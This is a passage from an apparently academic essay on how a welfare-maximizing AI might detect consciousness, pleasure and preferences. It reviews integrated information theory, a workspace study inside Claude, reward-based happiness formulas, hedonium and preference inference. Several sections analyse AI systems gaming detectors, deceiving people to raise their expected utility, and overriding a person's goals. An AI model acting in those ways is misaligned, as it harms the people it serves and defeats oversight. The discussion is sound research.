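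Butlin, Long and colleagues returned to the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), where they recommend using indicators to inform credences, or degrees of belief that a particular system is conscious. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) says that an indicator "shifts, rather than settles" the credence. Suppose someone gives a system a 10 percent chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds an indicator that is three times as common in conscious systems as in unconscious ones. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25 percent. For systems unlike any animal, however, there are no known cases from which to estimate that factor of three. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* raises a similar doubt about whether we can judge that a specific AI is conscious, even if computational functionalism allows that one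 could be.

### A formula over physical structure

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers something that looks more like the definition of diamond. It identifies consciousness with a property of physical cause and effect and gives a formula for its amount, called phi. Roughly, phi measures how much a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states beyond what they would if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. In a network where signals run only forwards, the later part has no effect on the earlier part, so there is always a cut that loses nothing in one direction. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) notes that current feedforward neural networks therefore have low phi. Phi depends on the hardware, not the program, so two computers running the same software could have different values.

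The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist* (2014) that simple, regular circuits can have an enormous phi. In the exchange that followed, he and Tononi discussed a flat grid of identical logic gates, each with connections to its neighbours. A rough calculation shows why the grid scores so high. To avoid choosing a cut that merely chips off a corner, the version of the formula that Aaronson used looks for the cut with the lowest ratio

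(information lost across the cut) ÷ (size of the smaller piece)

Suppose the grid has *n* gates on each side and each severed connection loses one unit. Cutting off one corner gate severs two connections, for a ratio of 2. Cutting the grid down the middle severs *n* connections and leaves *n*²/2 gates in each half, for a ratio of 2/*n*, which is much lower if the grid is large. The formula therefore uses the middle cut, and phi is about *n*. Because *n* has no upper limit, a big enough grid would be more conscious than any human, although it does nothing anyone would call thinking.

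Aaronson took this as a refutation. Tononi accepted and defended the conclusion, pointing out that parts of the cortex that seem to underlie our experience of space are arranged like grids. His position is consistent, but an AI that took phi as its definition of experience would have a strong reason to build grids. It would also have trouble computing phi, since there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to split a system of only 300 elements in two.

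### Testing two theories against each other

If one theory of consciousness were clearly correct, an AI's designers could use it and drop the rest. The most thorough attempt so far to compare two of them is the Cogitate consortium's study, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of the two theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

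The study included 256 people. Researchers measured brain activity in 120 with functional MRI and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown facing forwards, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for a few particular targets, so the researchers could check whether the brain represented an image even when it was irrelevant to the task.

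| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back of the cortex; prefrontal data should add nothing | Prefrontal cortex too | Category showed up in both regions, orientation reliably only at the back; prefrontal data added nothing |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it vanishes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts as predicted |
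| Which areas synchronize? | Early visual areas with areas for faces and objects, throughout | Prefrontal cortex with areas for faces and objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; an exploratory one found brief links of both kinds |

Using activity recorded by the intracranial electrodes, a classifier could tell faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time from the back of the cortex and about 70 percent of the time from prefrontal areas, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The prefrontal result gave workspace theory some support, but its proponents could not explain why the expected burst was missing when the image vanished, since what the person saw had changed. The main problem for integrated information theory was the absence of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where it should have appeared.

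Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, because the mathematical or computational core is hard to test. A theorist can change the location and keep the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* treats the results as a lesson about measurement more than about either theory, since several rival theories share the predictions that failed. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. For now, an AI's designers could not justify hard-coding either theory.

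### A workspace inside a language model

The functional core of workspace theory does not mention neurons, so researchers can look for it in machines. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. They looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for information that was available for it to put into words.

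A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, that every layer updates. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

Jℓ = average of (change in the final vector) ÷ (small change in the vector at layer ℓ)

over a thousand sample texts, counting effects on the current position and on all later ones. When they applied Jℓ to a vector and then used the model's own rule for turning final vectors into words, they got a ranked list of the words that the vector disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts instead of what it happens to be saying in one. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such word-directions the J-space.

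The contents of the J-space did more than prepare speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the results that impressed them most. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in its J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued to write fluent Spanish. Removing the main J-space contents impaired flexible reasoning and left most routine abilities intact. The model's count of characters in a line, which it uses to decide when to start a new line, stayed outside the J-space unless a task required the count.

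This is evidence of access consciousness in the functional sense, meaning that some information is available for report, reasoning and control. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has phenomenal consciousness. They note that, unlike in the brain, the broadcast happens in a single forward pass without feedback loops. They also say it is unclear whether information enters by the sudden, competitive ignition that workspace theorists describe, though in later analyses ambiguous evidence did resolve abruptly into one interpretation. They add that the results have no bearing on theories that tie consciousness to physical causal structure or biology.

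Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, wrote one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited. They hold that a person's being conscious of something is the same thing as its entering the workspace, so they think the study shows many of the ingredients of consciousness in a machine. But they stress that Claude has no lasting memory of its conversations and no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain.

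That last absence matters most if the AI's target is pleasure. The word "panic" sometimes appeared in the J-space during safety tests, even when the model wrote nothing about panic. But the method identifies concepts that the model is ready to name. This doesn't show that the model felt panic, since a novelist, for example, can think about panic without feeling it.

### Reading pleasantness

Even with a perfect consciousness detector, the AI could not tell joy from misery. A person in agony might score as high on the complexity index as a person in love, and phi measures the amount of consciousness but not its pleasantness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions a separate catalogue by Campero (2024) of computational indicators for conscious states with valence.

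In humans, researchers can again calibrate a detector against what people report. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues trained software to recognize a pattern of brain activity that accompanied painful heat. They ran four studies with 114 people in total. In the first, the pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94 percent sensitivity and specificity, and in the last it weakened when people received an opioid painkiller. Specificity fell to 73 percent when the researchers used the pattern to distinguish painful heat from the distress of looking at a picture of a former partner after a break-up. So even in humans, a detector for one unpleasant state may confuse it with another.

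For animals, the most useful finding is that pleasure and motivation can occur separately. *Pleasure Systems in the Brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews decades of work on the two, which it calls "liking" and "wanting". Sugar on the tongue makes rats, apes and human babies lick their lips, while a bitter taste makes them gape. Rats that have lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger often associated with pleasure, will starve in front of food, yet they still lick their lips as before if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with too much dopamine work harder for sweet food without seeming to enjoy it more. Stimulating small "hotspots" in the brain with opioids does increase the signs of enjoyment. An AI that inferred pleasure from effort or dopamine could therefore make animals want things more without giving them more pleasure.

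The facial reactions aren't a reliable sign of conscious pleasure either. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *The Taste Reactivity Test*, found that rats still made them after surgery had disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain. This is one reason for the quotation marks around "liking", which refers to a brain process that may or may not be conscious.

For artificial agents, Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed a formula in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A reinforcement learner receives numerical rewards and learns to estimate the value of its situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Its happiness at a given step is

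*r* + γ*V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *V* is its estimate of value and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. An agent is happy, in other words, when things go better than it expected. The definition has some support from human data. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being*, had people play gambling games and found that their reported happiness from moment to moment depended on whether recent rewards had beaten their expectations. Other formal proposals identify happiness with an agent's belief that its preferences are satisfied.

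The formula gives strange results as a definition of happiness for an optimizer to maximize. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, the correct value of its situation is 10. If the agent's estimate is correct, its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. But if its designer fixes the estimate at zero and turns off learning, its happiness is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at every step, because it never learns to expect the reward. Such an agent could be built in a few lines of code, and the definition doesn't require it to feel anything.

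### Intensity and the number of subjects

When two people rate a pleasure at 7 out of 10, nobody knows whether they feel it equally strongly. With people, it seems fair to assume that similar brains produce similar intensities. Little of that assumption holds for machines, as Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness shows. If a programmer multiplies all of an agent's rewards by a thousand, its value estimates grow in proportion and it makes the same choices. Its happiness under the definition is nevertheless a thousand times greater, so an AI could raise total happiness by editing a constant.

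Counting experiences or subjects in machines raises problems that rarely come up with animals. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. He also concluded that a computer with unreliable components or partly parallel circuits could contain a fractional number of identical experiences. A language model that holds thousands of conversations at once might likewise be one subject, thousands of subjects or none. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) treats this question as separate from the one that theory-based indicators address. Indicators concern structures that may produce consciousness, and a system could have many of these structures while it remained unclear whether there was a definite subject to have the experience.

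### Minds designed to score well

The evidence for all these detectors comes from humans and other animals, in which many features occur together. A person enjoying a meal usually has a complex cortex, a working global workspace, active opioid hotspots, a smile and the ability to say that the food is good. Because these features evolved together in the same organisms, any of them can indicate the rest. But someone who designs a mind from scratch can include one and leave out the others. We then cannot tell from the evidence which of them mattered, and confirming a detector in monkeys and mice would not help, because their brains resemble ours.

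An optimizer makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever satisfies the detector with the fewest resources. Suppose a detector wrongly reports bliss in one possible design in a million. A search through a billion designs will find about a thousand such errors. If a program that merely triggers the detector takes fewer resources to run than a happy mind does, the optimizer will choose the program, just as the agent with the reward button chose a plastic apricot. No existing test has an error rate close to one in a million. Even the complexity index, which made no mistakes among 150 people, could have a true error rate of up to about 2 percent in similar people.

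False negatives matter too. A mind very unlike ours might suffer without having any of the features a detector looks for, and an AI that relied on the detector would miss that suffering.

### A copied moment of bliss

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The term comes from a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*. People often picture it as the happiest moment of the happiest life, copied across the universe. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Hedonium's semantic problem* that such copies might not be happy at all.

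Armstrong begins with a program that keeps raising a variable called "My_happiness" while repeating that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would appear to describe misery, because only our reading of the label connects it to happiness. Armstrong holds that a program's symbols must correspond to a world that the program can predict and act on, possibly a virtual one, to mean something. He compares Napoleon at Waterloo with a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms from random particles by chance, that happens to go through the same mental steps. Unlike Napoleon's thoughts, which are about a battle, the Boltzmann brain's thoughts are about nothing around it, and its predictions are worthless.

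Armstrong then considers what a happy moment contains. Suppose the copied moment includes a fond memory. A tag that points to a memory stored elsewhere isn't enough, because someone could replace what it points to without changing the program that runs. The program itself has to form, retrieve and use memories. Or suppose the moment includes the expectation of more happiness. An expectation can turn out wrong, and its owner can revise it. If the same moment runs trillions of times, the expectation is either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. A designer who puts back enough to secure all these meanings ends up with a population of varied agents who explore, learn and are extremely happy. Armstrong says he would probably not object to that, but he would no longer call it hedonium.

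Critics have replied that Armstrong conflates meaning with experience. The Boltzmann brain goes through the same internal process as Napoleon, and it is hard to see why a battle outside the skull should change how things feel. If feeling depends on something like global availability within a system, a happy program may need to be fairly complex, but perhaps no more so than an animal. Armstrong answers that a mind also needs enough interaction with an environment to fix what its states are about, so the minimum complexity should be higher. Another objection is that people whose pleasure centres receive constant electrical stimulation could presumably have a great deal of pleasure and very little else, so it would be odd if a digital version needed a rich life. Armstrong is not sure that such people would remain human in the relevant sense if they never used their memories and would lose nothing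 by a lobotomy.

The critics seem to be right about simple pleasures. Armstrong's cases rely on memory and expectation, which are about things, whereas the pleasure of a warm bath needn't be about anything. Casarotto and colleagues' sleepers also had experiences while cut off from their surroundings, although Armstrong could say that their concepts had acquired meaning while they were awake. His argument is more convincing as a warning about verification. If the only sign of happiness in a program is a label, its designers have no grounds for calling it happy. Putting the program in a virtual world that makes its beliefs about its surroundings true would not show that it feels anything.

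### Whether there is anything to find

Some philosophers deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, holds that experiences seem to have an ineffable felt quality because introspection misrepresents brain processes. He compares this to seeing someone apparently move objects by thought, where a sensible investigator would look for a trick before revising physics. He accepts that people see colours and have pains, if this means that they are in brain states with the usual causes and effects. He calls the physical properties that introspection misrepresents "quasi-phenomenal". Dehaene and Naccache lean towards a similar view. They expect the puzzle about felt experience to disappear once science explains how brains process conscious information, and think our own consciousness may be a kind of user illusion.

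If an AI with a hedonic target came to agree with Frankish, the effect would depend on how its designers specified the target. If they meant phenomenal consciousness in the sense that Frankish rejects, the AI would be in the same position as Tegmark's AI after it discovered that there are no souls. Like the atoms-only agent, it might then build conscious grids on the small chance that its target exists after all. If the designers meant whatever state people are in when they call something pleasant, the discovery would be more like learning that heat is the motion of particles, and the target would still exist.

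In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), Kammerer argues that illusionists cannot simply assume that values stay the same. Pain seems bad because of how it feels. If phenomenal feelings don't exist, illusionists must either accept that pain isn't bad for the reason people supposed, which may have unwelcome consequences, or explain why its badness never depended on phenomenal feeling. In *Ethics without Sentience* (2022), he extends the argument to materialists in general, including those who think that phenomenal consciousness is real and physical. Our main reason for thinking that experience has special value comes from introspection. But introspection also makes experience seem to be more than a physical process, which is false if materialism is true. Kammerer concludes that we should not trust introspection about the special value of experience either.

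In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung (2024) replies that physicalism gives us no reason to think introspection is wrong about whether experience matters, even if it is wrong about what experience is made of. People who believed that gods threw lightning were wrong about its nature but right that it was dangerous. Dung also considers the worry that physicalism leaves no fact of the matter about whether some creatures are sentient. He replies that physicalists need to accept only moderate indeterminacy of this kind, and that sentience can still determine moral status if they do.

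This is a good answer for physicalists who believe in phenomenal consciousness. It helps illusionists less, because if nothing has the property that introspection seems to reveal, the value must attach to something else. The natural candidates are quasi-phenomenal states, and Dung had already suggested in *Does Illusionism Imply Skepticism of Animal Consciousness?* (2022) that illusionists can ask which animals have them. But an AI would need to know exactly which physical feature to look for. If it is the process that makes a rat lick its lips, a brainstem could be enough to produce it. If it also includes an introspective impression that something feels good, a rat that cannot introspect would lack it, however much the rat seemed to enjoy its sugar.

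## Recognizing preferences and what they are about

An AI that aims to satisfy preferences has to find the agents in its world model and their attitudes, and also the states of affairs those attitudes are about. Neither task requires it to settle whether a rat's enjoyment feels like anything. The AI could succeed at one task and fail at the other. For example, it could know that Ruth wants Dana to care about her but have nothing in its model that corresponds to caring. Or it could represent Dana's feelings perfectly but wrongly conclude that Ruth wants only company.

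The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) further divides the search for attitudes into finding which physical structures have preferences and finding where in those structures the preferences are. If behaviour is all that matters, everything has preferences, including a marble, whose preferences are satisfied when it rests at the bottom of a bowl. Under a stricter standard, evolution might still count, because it resembles an agent enough that it seems to aim at copying DNA. But few people would feel obliged to satisfy that preference by storing large amounts of DNA.

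### Telling agents from other systems

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and that no further inner ingredient is needed. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what serves those wants. He distinguished this from the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics.

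Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They replace Dennett's game-playing computer with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

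They turn this comparison into a probability. A device, in their terms, follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent usually takes the best action for some goal. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device rules, and A the probability averaged over all the goals. Starting from even odds,

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Researchers tested a formula that compares how probable it is that something is a device or an agent. They applied it to a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, while an agent could want any one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was over 900 times more probable. The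 agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the result depended on whether the researchers allowed agents to change their goals. Caspar Oesterheld's formula for extracting preferences from matter takes a similar statistical approach.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a test considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to. They define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions came to have different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go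 with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. The rock would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

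A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained AI policies the same way, since a policy that no longer learns will not adapt to a change, but training would have produced a different policy if the change had been present then. Including the design process makes sense for predicting what a system will tend to do, but it is awkward for an AI trying to satisfy preferences, because the AI would have found a goal without learning whether it belongs to the thermostat or to the engineers.

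Goal-directed behaviour may not be enough for welfare. Kenton and colleagues' examples include a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit, and few people think a firm's profits are good for the firm in the way that friendship is good for Ruth. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in the radios being on. In a 2019 paper, Heathwood argued that satisfying such merely behavioural desires does a being no good, and that only desires involving genuine attraction to their objects count towards welfare. He compared a being with only behavioural desires to the chess computer Deep Blue. If he is right, the AI has to recognize attraction as well as agency. Attraction may be a conscious state, in which case an AI that pursues preference satisfaction also faces part of the problem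 of recognizing experience.

### One behaviour, several sets of preferences

Once the AI has found an agent, it has to work out what the agent wants. A common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, uses behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. The technique usually assumes that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people make systematic mistakes. If someone oversleeps every weekday and misses the bus, an AI that makes this assumption will infer that they prefer to miss it.

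Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could infer if it made no assumptions about how rational a person is. They gave the AI every other advantage by supposing that it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. This complete pattern of behaviour is her policy, π. They call whatever turns a reward function R into a policy a planner, *p*, which includes all her biases and errors. A pair of planner and reward function fits her if

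p(R) = π

The AI knows a person's behavior, π, and needs to infer their preferences, R. Suppose that on every free evening Ruth can visit Dana or stay at home, and she always visits Dana. At least three pairs, each made up of a set of preferences and a way of choosing actions based on them, fit this behavior.

| Planner | Reward for visiting | Reward for staying home | What Ruth does | How to help her |
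|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Visits | Make visits easier |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Visits | Keep her at home |
| Indifferent: visits whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Visits | No reason to do anything |

Offering Ruth other choices would not help, because reversing both the sign of every reward and the planner leaves her choice in every situation the same. Her testimony would not help either, because saying that she loves the visits is one more action, and an anti-rational Ruth would say it too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. An AI that picks a reward function and maximizes it therefore cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the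 worst possible one.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any pair that fits Ruth, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward function to recover her policy, and a few more can turn that policy into a trivial pair, such as the indifferent planner with zero reward. So some trivial pair is always almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits her. The anti-rational pair is also about as simple as the rational one, because a program that finds the lowest number is no longer than one that finds the highest.

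"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that the correct pair of planner and reward function takes longer to describe than the trivial pairs, because it must also specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how big those mistakes are, which the person's policy does not. In one experiment the paper cites, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that stated how much those people really wanted the chocolate would have to specify the exact size of this distortion.

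Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. They call a pair correct if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has formalized. The conjecture matters because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit. If the correct pair turned out to be the shortest description of Ruth, even a few extra lines could make the trivial pairs much less probable. Even then, simplicity probably wouldn't rule out the anti-rational pair.

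### What could break the tie

People routinely attribute preferences to each other, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example could be that a person who calmly regrets a choice the next day probably made a mistake. Designers could give an AI such assumptions and let it infer the rest from data. Other researchers have had some success with narrower assumptions. For example, they assume that a person discounts the future in a particular irrational way, then infer both the bias and her preferences from her behaviour.

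The AI could also examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite reward functions lead to the same action. But if we could read Alice's algorithm and see that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above 50 percent, we would know that she wanted the money.

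This works only if we know that the part of the algorithm labelled "cards" is about cards. The same problem arose with the program that had a rising variable called "My_happiness", and a brain has no labels. Still, the example shows that the theorem concerns only behaviour. Two Ruths with identical policies could have different brains, and a neuroscientist who knew which brain processes detect errors might be able to tell them apart.

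An AI that is unsure about someone's preferences may also find it worthwhile to change her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can either leave a person alone or turn her into a perfect pursuer of some new goal. It thinks there is a small probability, ε, that a person who now pursues the new goal has really wanted it in these altered circumstances all along. The expected score for changing her is

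ε × (how well she achieves the new goal) + (1 − ε) × (how well she achieves her original goal along the way)

The AI chooses the new goal, so it can look for one that is very easy to achieve and barely interferes with the original. If the person wasn't already fully rational, it can do even better by keeping her goal and removing her ability to make mistakes. In both cases it overrides her while maximizing its estimate of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like a right to self-determination.

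### Reading preferences with language models, and in them

Developers now often rely on the assumptions about people that language models have absorbed from human writing. They ask a model how much a person would pay for various things, given her description of what she likes, and fit a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers are consistent enough for this. If a model judges that someone would pay $40 for a concert and $25 for a book, it should also judge that she would be indifferent between the concert and the book plus $15. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. A model's assumptions about a person may be sensible, but an AI that optimizes a function fitted to the model's answers will also optimize the errors in the fit.

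Language models may also have preferences of their own, in which case a preference target might have to include them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position, and fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

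Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. When researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models. They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes, which implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. These ratios call for some caution because the researchers fitted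 a logarithmic curve to the number of lives. If a model's preferences change little with that number, even a slight leaning towards one country produces a large ratio.

Critics have tested three assumptions behind this work. One is that the models had preferences before anyone forced them to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral option, and reports that the models ranked countries in a hierarchy when they could not answer neutrally. It argues that the question format largely creates the preferences that researchers measure.

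Another assumption is that preferences that fit one list of outcomes will extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, forming a ladder of seven rungs. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and had models compare every rung with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. With reasoning off, 25.3 percent of ladder-and-alternative pairings had no reversals for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54.1 percent for the middle one and 41.3 percent for the largest. With reasoning on, the figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent. The test is strict, since one small dip in seven rungs counts as a failure, but the middle model's lead over the largest doesn't fit the claim that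 coherence grows with scale.

The most important assumption behind a preference target is that models' rankings influence what they do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4 percent of choices not used to fit them. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome was high in the model's ranking in one version and low in the other. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, as shown by the judges preferring the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt simply stressed the importance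 of a strong performance.

This is good evidence that a ranking can be coherent without motivating effort. The rankings may still predict behaviour in some settings, since Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should study choices that a model takes to be real, and its own experiments use choices among actual tasks. It reports that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in such choices. On Dennett's view, an AI should attribute a desire where the attribution predicts behaviour across many settings. By that standard, the rankings from forced choices are weak candidates for desires.

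### What the wishes refer to

Even if the AI knows exactly what Ruth wants, in her own terms, it still has to find what those terms refer to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He observes that people care about latent variables in their own models of the world. Ruth wants Dana's affection, which she has never seen but infers from visits and remembered conversations.

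In symbols, let Z stand for the things in a person's model that she cares about, and U(Z) for how good they are by her lights. She chooses the action with the highest expected U(Z), and she uses her own model and observations to work out the expectation. An AI could raise that expectation by deceiving her. A preference target requires it to raise U(Z) itself, but Z is a part of her model, and the AI's model may be quite different. Wentworth lists several ways in which this can fail:

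- Z may not correspond to anything in the AI's model, or in the world.
- The person may never have estimated Z, because people work out most things only when they need them.
- Her observations may not determine Z, however carefully she thinks.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a country he rarely thinks about. He would much prefer the world without it, but he probably won't notice it in the pictures, so he will rank the two worlds about equally. *The pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI trained only on such rankings will treat suffering as acceptable as long as people can't see it.

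De Blanc's method for translating between models is one way to look for Z, but it can't find affection that has no effect on behavior. The AI would need other evidence about what Ruth means by caring, such as how she talks about people who only pretend to care.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in a 2012 essay, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, that people have not solved this problem for themselves. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to the everyday objects in its model of the world. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because the new model contains no coins. People who learn physics don't crash. But Dai thought our values also refer to a model in which oneself, other people and inanimate matter are basic kinds of thing, although the world doesn't divide neatly into those three.

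We mostly manage by using the everyday model for everyday decisions and physics for other purposes. This becomes difficult when a decision needs both. Someone who selfishly wants her own pain to stop has a clear goal until a machine can copy her brain. She then has to decide whether a copy's pain is her own. The everyday model doesn't distinguish her pain from the pain of someone with her memories, because before copying the two were always the same. Dai was not sure that people have any procedure for resolving such cases.

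### How friendship returns through preferences

An AI that pursues preference satisfaction must be able to recognize friendship if anyone wants it. Its designers can leave each person to decide whether friendship is good for her, but if Ruth wants real friendship, the AI can satisfy her preference only if it can tell whether she has it. A designer who drops friendship from a list of objective goods because nobody can define it well enough will have the same problem with preferences as soon as one person wants a friend.

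Recognizing what people's preferences are about is in some ways a larger task than recognizing the goods on an objective list. A list is finite, and its designers can leave out anything they don't know how to recognize. But people want all sorts of things, including justice, an heir, a proof of a conjecture, God's approval, and peace for a grandfather's ghost. If ghosts probably don't exist, the AI has to decide whether the grandson's wish lapses, becomes a wish about his grandfather's reputation, or stays in force on the small chance that they do. The AI also needs to know what each person means by a concept. Another woman in Ruth's position might call someone a friend for being reliable, and an AI that looked for affection would be looking for the wrong thing.

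A preference target has one advantage over an objective list, whose designers have to define friendship for everyone: Ruth's own use of the word gives the AI evidence about which kind of friendship she wants. If she hasn't decided whether a person who acts from duty can be a friend, the AI might reasonably treat her preference as undecided too.

### Asking the person

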